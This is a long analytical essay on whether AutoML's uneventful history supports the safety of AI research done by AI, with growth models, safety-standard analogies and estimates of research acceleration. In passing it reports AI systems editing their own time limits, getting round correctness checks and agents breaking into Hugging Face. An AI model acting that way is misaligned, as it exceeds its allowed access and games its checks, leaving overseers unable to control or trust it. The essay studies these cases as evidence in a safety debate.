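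A year of autoresearch without accidents would be evidence about its current set-up of short runs, small models and readable changes, but weaker evidence about the same agent with a different instruction file and more access. In his announcement, which Garry's List reproduces, Karpathy says the aim is for research to progress indefinitely without a person's involvement.

### What stays fixed while a system improves

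Two surveys from 2026 classify systems by what stays fixed while they improve, rather than by how general they are. Chen and colleagues distinguish bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed external evaluator, from open-ended recursive self-improvement. In the latter, the system also changes how it improves or the criteria it improves against, and no external standard stays fixed.

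Luo and colleagues propose a controlled test of whether a system has gone beyond using a fixed procedure to make improvements, as the 2016 architecture search did. The tester gives the system new failures to repair, once with the knowledge it gained from earlier repairs and once without, and compares how well the two versions teach identical learners. The system must then use that knowledge to revise itself, and the revised version must outperform both its predecessor and a revision made without the knowledge.

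These distinctions give step 3 some of its best support. By Chen and colleagues' test, autoresearch belongs in the same category as AutoML, as do nearly all the systems they surveyed. Even A-Evolve-Training worked towards an objective and within a search space that people had chosen. It is therefore reasonable to argue that most current AI research by AI is a more capable form of AutoML.

A fixed evaluator keeps the system's goal from drifting, but it doesn't limit what the system does to reach that goal. The AI Scientist, for example, tried to edit its own time limit. A bounded system can therefore cause harm through its access to other things, even if its evaluator never changes.

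### Too broad or too narrow

To use the record, a defender of step 3 has to name a class that contains both the old programs and the new models. The class "AI systems that improve AI" contains both, but its record isn't clean, because it includes the research system that edited its time limit and the one that got round its own correctness check. If the defender widens the class to all general agents with set tasks, it also includes the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

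If the class is "programs that choose among options people have listed", it has no known disasters, but it doesn't include research-capable models. The defender has trouble finding a class that includes them and also has a clean record.

One way out is to count only catastrophes. Then even the broad class has a clean record, because none of these incidents killed anybody. This is fair as far as it goes, but nearly all of the relevant evidence then comes from the last few years. The AI Scientist appeared in 2024. If each year since then is one trial, two years without a catastrophe give

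(1 − p)² = 0.05, so p ≈ 78%

as the upper bound on the yearly chance of one. The true figure is surely far lower, but the record isn't what shows it. Counting experiments instead of years would lower the bound, though most of those experiments used models weaker than the ones that people now worry about.

A better defence is that general models still run inside fixed tasks and budgets. *ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a system that does AI research to make language models safer. In each round, automated attackers look for prompts that make a model misbehave. The system then tries different training methods, data mixtures and hyperparameters to fix the weaknesses. It adopts a new version of the model only if that version is safer, still follows instructions and doesn't refuse too many harmless requests. It stops when no candidate passes or after a set number of rounds. The paper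 calls the process recursive only in a bounded sense, because the search procedure and the tests stay the same.

The average success rate of X-Teaming, an attack the system had not trained its models against, fell from 86.01% to 31.45% across four models. So a general system can do useful research under limits much like those on a tuning service, and a ban on all AI that improves AI would also stop this kind of safety work.

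However, a fixed task and budget protect people only while the system stays within them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also had a set task. A tuning program stays within its limits because it has no means of leaving them. General agents often do have the means, so their safety depends on how they behave and how well people have secured the computer. AutoML's history provides very little evidence about either.

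Defenders can also object to how critics use the word "narrow". If critics classify systems as narrow or general by whether they have done harm, then "narrow systems are safe" is true by definition and no record could count against it. For example, someone in 2019 might well have named AutoML-Zero's search over whole learning algorithms as the dangerous step, then called it narrow once it had proved harmless.

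The remedy is to choose the properties before looking at the outcomes. People can check all five properties in the table when they build a system, by reading its list of operations and its permissions. The properties also support a testable prediction that models with wide access and little supervision will produce more gamed scores and unauthorised actions than the old tuning programs did. If such models ran for years and careful searches found no more of either, that would count strongly against the narrow-scope reply. The evidence so far supports the prediction, although the known cases are too few and too selective to give a rate. The same rule applies to defenders of the AutoML argument, who can't count The AI Scientist as AI improving AI when it writes a paper and leave it out when it edits its time limit.

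### Software that is "proven in use"

Safety engineers face a similar question when someone wants to put old software into a new machine. Andy Loebl worked on one such case for the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, between 2008 and 2010. A company and its partner wanted to use their software in new power reactors, arguing that it had run for four or five decades without failure. Loebl's job was to find grounds for accepting or rejecting that claim, he recalled in an email to a mailing list for safety specialists, *Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW* (Loebl, 2013).

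IEC 61508, published by the International Electrotechnical Commission, is the main international standard for safety-related electronics. It has four safety levels. The lowest allows less than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours of operation, and the highest less than one in 100 million. A supplier can sometimes meet the standard by showing that software is "proven in use", meaning that its past operation is good enough evidence for the new job.

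The 2010 version of the standard required only that the old and new uses be "sufficiently similar". *Assessing Critical SW as "Proven in Use"* (Ladkin, 2013) uses a hypothetical case to show why this was too loose. A supplier has a temperature sensor whose software has run for over half a million hours without a dangerous failure. By the rule of three, that is enough for the lowest safety level. The supplier then replaces some discontinued chips with new ones that respond to the software's commands in the same way, and sells the sensor to a plant that regularly gets very hot.

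The sensor can operate at that temperature, and its software hasn't changed. But the new chips send out more error signals in the heat, sometimes four at once, which was too rare to matter in the old plants. The space for recording the errors overflows and the program crashes. The sensor now fails about once every two weeks, but the standard allows about one failure in ten years. The half a million hours were recorded under different conditions.

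The later rules are much stricter. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2016) requires the supplier to document all the combinations of inputs, sequences of operations and timings that will occur in the new use, and these must have occurred with the same relative frequency in the old use. The hardware and the pattern of demands must be identical in both uses. Even if the software passes, the supplier can make the claim only for the two lowest safety levels. EEMUA's *Prior use* describes a related rule for existing devices, which calls for data from "very similar applications".

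A tuning service that runs next year's jobs on the same machines, with the same kinds of ranges, might come close to meeting these conditions. A research-capable model couldn't meet them based on AutoML's record, because its software, hardware and demands are different. In Ladkin's example, new chips and a hotter plant were enough to make the history misleading. A research-capable model's inputs also include the results of its own earlier experiments, so nobody can list in advance the combinations it will encounter.

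A defender could fairly reply that these rules suit small, stable programs in dangerous equipment, and that most commercial software would fail them without hurting anyone. A system that doesn't qualify as proven in use may still be safe, but its supplier needs other evidence. Omron's *Can an E/E/PE safety-related system contain hardware and/or software that was not*, a maker's guide to the standard, explains that a proven-in-use claim also relies on analysis and testing if the earlier conditions of use differ in any way. For a research-capable model, that would mean testing the model itself, with the tools and access it will have, and working out what it could damage if it behaved badly. AutoML's history could help with the second task, because it includes many searches whose scores went wrong but which did no damage because they had nothing to act on.

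## Why the gains from automated search did not compound

The second reply to the track-record argument is that AutoML's gains did not compound, so its uneventful history is weak evidence about systems with compounding gains. People who fear recursive self-improvement expect such compounding, with each gain making the next one larger or faster.

In 2012, Snoek and colleagues' program cut an image classifier's error from 18% to 14.98% by tuning nine hyperparameters. The improved classifier couldn't choose hyperparameters, and the program that chose them was no better after the run than before it. Running the program again on the same nine hyperparameters would probably have reduced the error only slightly more.

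### How one gain can lead to another

Suppose that a first improvement gives a gain g, and that each gain leads to another in the next round that is a fraction f of its size. The gains are then g, fg, f²g and so on, and they add up to

g + fg + f²g + … = g / (1 − f), for f below 1

Suppose the first round gives a gain g of 5%, and each later round gives f times the gain of the round before. If f is 0.1, the second round gives 0.5% and the third 0.05%, and the total comes to about 5.6%. The total is 10% if f is 0.5 and 50% if f is 0.9. If f is 1, every round adds another 5%, and if f is above 1, every round adds more than the one before, so in both cases the total grows without limit.

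The model leaves out new ideas from people, which can start a new series at any time, so a field can progress quickly even if f is zero. The term "recursive self-improvement" does not imply any particular value of f either. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, uses the term for gains that fizzle out, gains that multiply the speed of progress, and gains that explode.

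For most AutoML, f was close to zero because the improved model had no effect on the search. It was slightly above zero for Google's Vizier, which learned from earlier tuning jobs. But no amount of such learning lets a tuning job do better than the best configuration in its search space.

Two things complicate this explanation. First, if Drexler is right that the small gains do compound through the tools researchers build, f was above zero all along, but each round took as long as people needed to think of the next tool. Second, gains can compound within a single run in self-play, where a program learns a game by playing against itself, because its opponent gets stronger as it does. AlphaGo Zero taught itself Go this way in three days and far surpassed human players. This supports people who cite the track record as evidence of safety, since some machine learning gains have compounded without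 harm, although the program could only get better at Go.

### How small the gains were

The first gain, g, was often small too. Measuring it requires comparing a clever search with a simple one that has the same options and a similar amount of computing. Early papers on architecture search rarely made this comparison properly. In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) note that the paper introducing ENAS, a leading method, had compared it with a single randomly chosen network. They also checked 12 papers on new methods from three leading conferences and found that none gave enough material to reproduce its results exactly.

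They then tested two forms of random search against ENAS and a newer method called DARTS. ENAS uses a trained controller, like Zoph and Le's method. DARTS starts with a blend of all possible operations, adjusts the proportions during training, and keeps the strongest. Both random searches drew networks from the space that people had designed for DARTS.

The first random search used early stopping. It trained each network for one pass through the data, kept the best quarter, trained those four times as long, and repeated the process up to a maximum of 300 passes per network. It tried more than 300 recurrent cells for Penn Treebank, the text collection from the 2016 experiment, in two GPU-days, and more than 700 image networks for CIFAR-10 in nine.

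The second used shared weights. The program trained one large set of weights, using a different random network at each step, then scored thousands of random networks with those weights instead of training each one separately. It retrained only the best from scratch.

| Method | Perplexity on Penn Treebank | Error on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| ENAS, as published | 56.3 | 2.89% |
| DARTS, rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 55.9 | 2.78% |
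| Random search with early stopping | 56.4 | 3.03% |
| Random search with shared weights | 55.5 | 2.85% |

Lower is better in both columns. The CIFAR-10 errors are averages over ten training runs, except for ENAS, which is a best result. The best run for random search with early stopping reached 2.85%. The random searches therefore roughly matched the specialised ones. Luck also affected the results. When Li and Talwalkar repeated the shared-weights search on Penn Treebank with new random seeds, it scored 56.5 instead of 55.5.

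Their table also shows that people soon overtook the 2016 controller, whose best cell had a perplexity of 62.4. By 2019 an ordinary LSTM with a better training recipe had reached 57.3. A further hand-designed change, to the layer that predicts the next word, had brought an LSTM down to 54.4, which was better than every search in the comparison.

Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, used an even weaker opponent. They did not let it search at all. For each of eight search methods and five image collections, they drew eight networks at random from the method's own search space and trained them all. They also ran the method eight times and trained the networks it chose in the same way. Then they compared the average accuracies:

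relative improvement = 100 × (searched − random) / random

The searched networks were worse than the random ones in 13 of the 40 comparisons. The results ranged from 3.44% worse to 2.87% better, with an average improvement of about 0.14%. Only one method, PDARTS, beat the random networks on all five collections.

The gains did not compound because people had designed the search spaces so well that almost any network in them worked. Yang and colleagues trained 214 random networks from the DARTS space on CIFAR-10, and their accuracies all fell between 96.18% and 97.56%. Changing only the random numbers used in training moved a network's accuracy by 0.13 points on average. The training recipe, which people had also written, mattered far more than the search. Going from the plainest recipe to the most elaborate added over three points, while the largest gain from any search on CIFAR-10 was 0.69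 points.

These comparisons are a little unfair to AutoML. When random networks already classify 97% of images correctly, a gain of half a percentage point removes a sixth of the remaining errors. The results also cover one kind of AutoML in carefully prepared search spaces, and the 2012 gain in image classification was much larger. But the comparisons show that people deserved some of the credit given to automatic search.

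The same holds for improvements in the searches themselves. Two well-known searches for image networks had used 2,000 and 3,150 GPU-days, while DARTS used about five to reach a similar error rate. A recursive loop would have to produce this kind of progress itself. Here researchers produced it by inventing shared weights and other shortcuts, and the networks found by earlier searches did not contribute.

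### A language model that sped up its own training

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses Google's Gemini language models to rewrite programs. One of the programs it rewrote helps to train Gemini, so its work can feed back into the models it relies on, a link that older AutoML lacked.

Training a language model is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. A kernel is low-level code that does one such operation on a chip, and it runs faster if it divides the tables into pieces that suit the hardware. AlphaEvolve searched for a rule for dividing the tables. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that AlphaEvolve had no description of the hardware and learned only from how long each version took to run. Its rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the one human experts designed. According to Google DeepMind (2025), this cut Gemini's training time by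 1%.

The two figures differ because the kernel accounts for a small share of the work. A kernel that runs 23% faster does the same multiplications in about 19% less time. If that cut total training time by 1%, the kernel had taken up only about 5% of it, so eliminating the kernel's running time entirely would have saved about 5%. In VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code*, DeepMind researcher Alexander Novikov says his team looks for critical pieces where a speed-up will have the most effect. AlphaEvolve's other gains were similar. It sped up a different kernel, used in many language models, by up to 32.5%, and Google Cloud reports that better scheduling recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average.

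This loop is real but weak. A 1% saving lets Google train the next Gemini slightly sooner or on slightly more data, and that model may then propose slightly better code. Suppose each round of savings is a tenth as large as the one before (an invented figure). The total saving would then level off at about 1.11%. The loop is also slow, because a gain reaches AlphaEvolve only after Google has trained and deployed a new model.

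AlphaEvolve also depends on people to decide what is worth improving, such as a kernel, and to set up each task. A user describes the problem, writes a working first program, and supplies the evaluator, the code that scores each new version. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the same division of labour for a cryptography task. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that experts spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions.

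AlphaEvolve may affect AI research more by saving engineers' time than by cutting Gemini's training time by 1%. Google DeepMind says that optimising a kernel used to take experts weeks and now takes days of automated experiments. Engineers can spend the time they save on other improvements, so part of the feedback runs through people, as in Drexler's account. AI companies have begun to measure how much such savings add up to across a whole laboratory.

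### Chollet and Yudkowsky on loops that already exist

The record of self-improvement is much broader if one counts loops that include people. François Chollet relied on that broader record in his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He knows AutoML well because he leads the development of Keras Tuner, a program that tunes hyperparameters, and co-wrote AutoKeras, an AutoML library.

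He argued that self-improving systems are everywhere and do not explode. Better manufacturing robots can make better manufacturing robots, a larger empire has more means to conquer, and a richer investor has more to invest. He thought science was perhaps the closest thing we have to a self-improving AI, since each discovery gives later scientists better tools. In his view, all such systems meet bottlenecks, diminishing returns and reactions from the world around them, so their progress is linear or levels off. On this view, AI that improves AI would become part of civilisation's long-running process of self-improvement without changing its character.

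An earlier essay, *The Singularity is not coming* (Chollet, 2012), models a field with 100 possible discoveries of random value and difficulty. Researchers arrive one after another, and each picks the most valuable set of discoveries that a career's effort allows. In Chollet's simulations, the first researcher achieved 801 points of impact on average, the second 310 and the third 246. He calls this an exponential decline, although the second drop is much smaller than the first.

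Chollet then applied the idea to an AI that does AI research and builds each finding into itself. Every discovery makes it faster, but each is worth less than the last by a factor greater than 1. Their total value is therefore finite, like the sum of the series above when f is below 1. The AI's speed levels off, its discoveries keep losing value, and its rate of progress falls towards zero. Chollet allows that progress could be exponential at first if there are enough big discoveries to make. He also allows for new paradigms that open up new discoveries, but he expects the value of those discoveries to decline in the same way.

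Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known proponents of the intelligence explosion hypothesis, answered the 2017 essay that December in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He accepted that the world is full of self-improving systems if the term means any process with a positive feedback loop, but he thought this definition grouped very different things together. A nuclear weapon also has a positive feedback loop, in which neutrons release more neutrons, and it runs far too fast for anyone nearby to react.

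He called Chollet's inference a case of "precedented, therefore harmless". His example is someone who argues that supernovas are no cause for concern because thermonuclear weapons also produce great heat by fusing light elements, and society has managed to control those. The track-record argument has the same flaw if it concludes that AI improving AI is safe because it has happened for decades, without checking how strong or fast the old loops were.

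Yudkowsky called Chollet's claim that self-improving systems do not grow exponentially in practice "Falsified by a graph of world GDP on almost any timescale." World output has grown roughly exponentially for a long time, but this settles less than he implies, because growth of a few per cent a year is exponential without being an explosion. The number of workers and the amount of capital also grew, so the graph doesn't show how much growth the feedback alone would have produced. Chollet's evidence that science progresses linearly is also weak, because it rests on impressions, such as that physics advanced no further between 1940 and 1990 than in the fifty years before. Yudkowsky broadly agreed with him about recent science, but blamed bureaucracy and the need to educate every new scientist from scratch, and he expected neither to hold back a single AI system.

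The two men disagree most sharply about bottlenecks. Chollet wrote that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. If he is right, faster thinking would soon run into other limits, such as computing power and the time experiments take. Yudkowsky asked what would happen if AI researchers could think a thousand times faster while their computers stayed the same. He suggested that progress might speed up by only a factor of 50, but that the pace would hardly stay the same. If so, the slow loops in Chollet's list may have been slow because people were part of them, and we can't infer from them what happens when AI does the thinking.

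Yudkowsky did not claim to have made the whole case for an intelligence explosion, and refuting Chollet's argument against one would not show that it will happen. The philosopher David Thorstad has since examined the main arguments for an explosion. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper on the singularity hypothesis, he found that many of the examples Nick Bostrom gave in 2014 describe plausible ways AI could improve rapidly but are not evidence that it will.

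### Crossing a threshold in small steps

Chollet and Yudkowsky were in effect arguing about whether f could reach 1. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, works out what that depends on. He borrows an idea from the study of epidemics, where the reproduction number is the average number of people that one infected person infects. An outbreak dies away if the number is below 1 and grows if it is above. His version for AI research is

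R = χa / σ

Here a is how much a small increase in AI's research ability would raise the productivity of later AI research if nothing got in the way. The fraction χ (chi) is the part of this benefit that survives testing, review and deployment and reaches the next system, and σ (sigma) is how much the same increase lowers productivity by using up the easier discoveries. The effects of an improvement weaken from one development cycle to the next if R is below 1 and grow if R is above 1.

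For example, suppose a small advance could raise research productivity by 3%, half of this gain gets through, and the remaining problems are then 2% harder. R is 0.5 × 3 / 2, or 0.75, and the effect fades. If better testing lets 80% of the gain through, R rises to 1.2 and the effect grows, although the AI is no more capable. For a program that tunes image classifiers, a is close to zero, so R is too, however many searches people run. In Burtsev's basic model, more computing power and more researchers speed up progress without changing R.

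The threshold matters because R can cross it smoothly. As an invented example with the simpler quantity f, suppose that f is 1.25 times the share of AI research that AI systems do, and that each first gain is 5%.

| AI's share of research | f | Total from a 5% gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 5% |
| 20% | 0.25 | 6.7% |
| 40% | 0.5 | 10% |
| 60% | 0.75 | 20% |
| 70% | 0.875 | 40% |
| 80% | 1 | No limit |

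A company that moved from 0% to 60% in three equal steps would have seen limited gains each time, but a fourth step of the same size would take it to the threshold. In this kind of process, a series of small safe steps therefore doesn't make the next small step safe. Its safety depends on how close f is to 1, which can't be inferred from a long history at low values like AutoML's, nearly all of which was in the top row.

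The example assumes that under full automation, each gain would produce a further gain larger than itself. If the further gain were only 0.8 times as large, f would stay below 1 even with no people involved, and growth would never become self-amplifying. Self-amplifying growth would matter for safety mainly because it would leave people less time to notice and correct mistakes between one system and the next, not because growth is itself harmful.

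Burtsev adds two limits that make crossing the threshold less dramatic than it sounds. One is delay. If it takes a time τ (tau) for an improvement to come back as faster research, then even with unlimited research effort an effect can't grow faster than at the rate

ln R / τ

With R at 1.2 and a delay of half a year, an effect would take nearly two years to double. The other limit is that discoveries run out, as in Chollet's model, so R can rise above 1 and then fall back. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, R starts at 0.75, peaks at about 1.06 and drops below 1 well before the system reaches human-level ability. Although R exceeds 1 only briefly, feedback still shortens the time to human-level AI from 24 years to 12.9, and the time from there to superhuman AI from 72 years to 11.8. When Burtsev multiplies the parameter *a* by five, the second interval shrinks to less than six months.

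These dates are not forecasts, because Burtsev set the 24 years to match surveys of experts and, he says, no direct measurements yet constrain the strength of the feedback. But in his scenarios, the same equations can produce either Chollet's fading progress or Yudkowsky's fast transition.

### Whether a gradual approach gives warning

People who expect a slow takeoff can accept the threshold and still be reassured, because they expect AI to approach it gradually. The researcher Paul Christiano made the best-known case for this view in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. He argued that before any AI is very good at improving AI, there will be AI that is mediocre at it, and that this weaker AI will already be speeding up progress. He expected the world economy to double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. He also doubted that handing the last part of a job to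 AI would cause a jump, because by then people would be contributing little.

The invented table partly supports him. As automation rises from 20% to 70%, the total from the same 5% gain grows from 6.7% to 40%, so anyone who measured the totals would see the threshold coming. This is a better argument for calm than AutoML's record because it relies on a quantity that people can track. But it works only if somebody does, and people who accept the argument from AutoML's record might see no need to.

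It is hard to tell early on whether a system is above the threshold, because the totals take time to diverge. If the first gain is 5%, a system with f at 0.875, safely below the threshold, has gained 13.2% after three rounds, and one with f at 1.1 has gained 16.6%. That difference would be easy to miss among the other causes of progress. After 20 rounds, the totals are 37% and 286%. If each round takes six months, the small difference appears after a year and a half and the large one after ten years. In Burtsev's model, too, effects just above the threshold grow so slowly that the process can look like ordinary acceleration.

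He therefore recommends measuring the parts of R instead of waiting for the results. Rising test scores can't establish the value of R, because heavy spending can produce fast progress when R is low, and progress can look ordinary when R is just above 1. More useful measurements would include how much a better AI system speeds up the research that follows, how much of that benefit reaches the next system, and how quickly the remaining problems get harder. The companies hold much of this information internally.

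Even complete figures from one company might not show whether gains compound, because improvements spread through published papers, shared software and staff who change jobs. Suppose two companies each get back 0.7 of every gain through their own research and another 0.4 from an equal gain at the other. Each would measure its own loop at 0.7 and conclude it was well below the threshold of 1, while the two together were at 1.1.

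## Whether the gains from research-capable models compound

AutoML's gains did not compound, mainly because a better image classifier did not help with the next search. Language models that write training code can help build their own successors, so a feedback loop now exists. Whether the gains compound depends on how strong that loop is, and economists have a growth model that shows what to measure.

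### A growth model with two exponents

The economist Charles Jones published the model in 1995 to describe how research produces new technology. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI. In its simplest form it is

growth rate of A = A^(−β) · S^λ

A is the level of the software, which doubles when researchers find a way to train an equally able model with half the computation. By one measure, software progress between 2019 and 2026 cut the computation needed to train a model that matches GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by a factor of 700. S is the research effort that goes into improving the software.

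The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much the growth rate rises with extra effort. It is usually below 1, because a larger team duplicates some of its work. If λ is 0.5, doubling the effort raises the growth rate by 41%. The exponent β (beta) determines how quickly further improvements get harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of A reduces the growth rate from the same effort by 29%.

With constant effort, growth therefore slows. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence of this in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has taken more and more research. Tuning programs do little to change this because the models they improve can't do research and so add nothing to S.

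Now suppose that AI does the research and that S rises in step with A. This could happen if software that is twice as efficient let a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Putting A in place of S gives

growth rate of A = A^(λ − β)

Growth speeds up as the software improves if λ is larger than β, and slows down if λ is smaller, even though AI does all the work. The table shows an invented example of each case, and in both the first doubling of A takes a year.

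| Doubling of A | λ = 0.75, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.5, β = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 10.1 months | 14.3 months |
| Third | 8.5 months | 17.0 months |
| Fourth | 7.1 months | 20.2 months |
| Fifth | 6.0 months | 24.0 months |

In the middle column, the doubling times shrink so quickly that even infinitely many of them add up to only a little over six years. Taken literally, the formula predicts infinitely good software at that point. Real software can't become infinitely good, so λ or β would have to change along the way, and the acceleration would end. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for the infinite case, but they are more interested in what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI speeds up its own progress without any growth in human labour, chips or other outside inputs. This could matter a great deal even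 if it lasted for only a few doublings.

In the right-hand column, the software still improves 32-fold in a little over seven years, so rapid progress alone does not show that gains compound.

The ratio λ/β corresponds to the reproduction number in Burtsev's model, and the threshold is again 1. The growth model has the advantage that economists have estimated its parameters for many industries and have begun to do so for AI.

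### When chips and experiments are scarce

The assumption that S rises in step with A is generous, because researchers test most of their ideas by training models. A company with ten times as many AI researchers and the same number of chips would soon have a long queue of experiments.

A simple way to include this is to make research effort depend equally on labour and on E, the computing available for experiments:

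S = A^0.5 · E^0.5

If E stays fixed, S rises only with the square root of A, and growth speeds up only if half of λ exceeds β. In the middle column of the table, half of λ is 0.375 and β is 0.5, so growth that was speeding up now slows down, and the fifth doubling takes 17 months instead of six.

Under this formula, extra researchers still help a little, however few chips there are. A stricter version would require a fixed amount of experimentation for each idea. Once all the chips were in use, more researchers would add nothing, S would stop rising, and growth would slow as it does with a fixed human workforce. Nobody knows which version is closer to the truth. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to estimate how well labour can replace experiments in AI research was inconclusive. They also cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments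 and 10% on final training runs, so a shortage of chips for experiments could matter a lot.

Revenue can loosen this limit, because a better model earns more and the company can spend the income on chips and data to build an even better one. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in their fuller model but leave it out of their estimate, partly because the larger economic loops will be slower.

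Progress can also stall when AI can improve only part of the software. Suppose that training has two steps that each use 50 units of compute, and that AI can improve only one of them. If that step needed a tenth of the compute, the total would fall from 100 units to 55, and if it needed none, the total would still be 50. Progress would come in a burst and then halt, a pattern Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. AlphaEvolve's faster kernel was an extreme example, since the kernel had taken up only about 5% of Gemini's training time.

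The gains may also be limited because many algorithmic improvements help mainly in very large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithms for the early phase of training have improved by a factor of 1.5 a year at small scale and 2.5 a year at the scale of the leading models. Models doing research might then discover methods that their company could not use until it had more chips. But human researchers may have found such methods only because they expected more chips every year. With a fixed supply, they might have looked for different methods.

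### An estimate of the feedback

For the gains to sustain an acceleration, the product of three quantities has to be greater than 1:

(return to research) × (gain in research effort per point of capability) × (points of capability per unit of software progress) > 1

When progress is steady, the return to research, λ/β, equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that software and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year, so the return is about 1.

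The measure of capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. Multiplying the software level by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points. The middle quantity must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point must make research more than about 15% more productive. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, two of Anthropic's models.

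To see what a point has been worth in practice, they start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. By 2026, Anthropic's engineers were reporting that Claude made them four times as productive. Spread evenly over the 16 points, this gives

4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

or 9% per point. That is below 15%, so Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, although it appears to be strengthening.

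They describe this as a back-of-the-envelope calculation. The fourfold figure comes from a survey about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, and they think it is very likely too high. If the true gain were twofold, each point would be worth only about 4%. Engineering is also only one part of research, so even an accurate figure for engineers would overstate the gain in research effort.

Other uncertainties point the opposite way. The estimate that software triples each year dates from 2024 and covers only the early phase of training. Cunningham and colleagues also list a 2026 estimate of tenfold a year for the whole process. Using that figure in their formula raises the return to research to about 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7% per point, so 9% would be enough. Their conclusion therefore depends on which estimate they use.

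An average over 16 points can also hide a recent rise. Cunningham and colleagues think that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 did much more for research productivity than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They cite OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research computing used by internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Anthropic's Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models. Both figures come from companies describing their own products, but they are consistent with a strengthening feedback loop. The calculation does not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

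Such an acceleration might be narrow. AI systems could become very good at work that a program can check, such as making code faster, but remain poor at work that is hard to score. Algorithms would then improve at a growing rate, while most of the economy changed much less.

### A year of faster progress at Anthropic

Seven weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave outsiders their best look so far at this loop inside a leading company. The nonprofit's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing used for training, staff numbers and AI use. METR accepted no payment, but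 Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

In the main measurement, which uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, the scores of the company's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to passages quoted by The Indian Express. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI but considered that figure very uncertain. Other causes probably contributed to the first part of the acceleration, in late 2025.

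The 1.9 figure depends on how METR did the analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or its models may be less tuned to tests than its competitors' models. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR's overall estimate was a rate about twice the old one, but it said that 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it.

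The 80% figure matters most to whether the gains compound, and outsiders can't check it. METR writes that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check but defended them. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised that the company would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

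The public record suggests that Anthropic understated its progress, even though its upcoming sale of shares to the public might have given it a reason to exaggerate. METR reviewed a risk report that Anthropic had published in August and found that it "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

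A doubled rate of progress is not yet evidence that the gains compound. If every researcher at a company got a good coding assistant in the same month and the assistant never improved, the rate of progress would jump, then gradually fall as the remaining problems got harder. If the gains compounded, the rate would keep rising after the jump. Comparing two periods can't distinguish these patterns, and a single year is a short period to judge from. METR's finding that AI's contribution grew over the year is some evidence of compounding.

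Cotra makes a less direct argument for a strong loop. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, asks how much faster researchers must be working if overall progress has doubled. Progress comes from better software and from more training computing, and only the software has sped up. If each had supplied half of the earlier progress, the software would have to improve three times as fast to double the total:

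before: 1 + 1 = 2

after: 3 + 1 = 4

Software progress depends on both labour and experiments. If they matter equally, as in the square-root formula above, tripling the output without extra experiments takes nine times the labour. Cotra puts the labour multiple at four to nine, to allow for uncertainty in the measured speed-up. She then raises her estimate to about ten because faster progress uses up the easier discoveries sooner.

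In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. This matches Cotra's figure, but METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered quickly and because one person's gain is not the whole company's. A cautious estimate based on output is much lower. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. Thomas Kwa of METR used this figure and standard economic assumptions to argue that coding agents make individual researchers more than twice as productive, according to METR's *Notes*.

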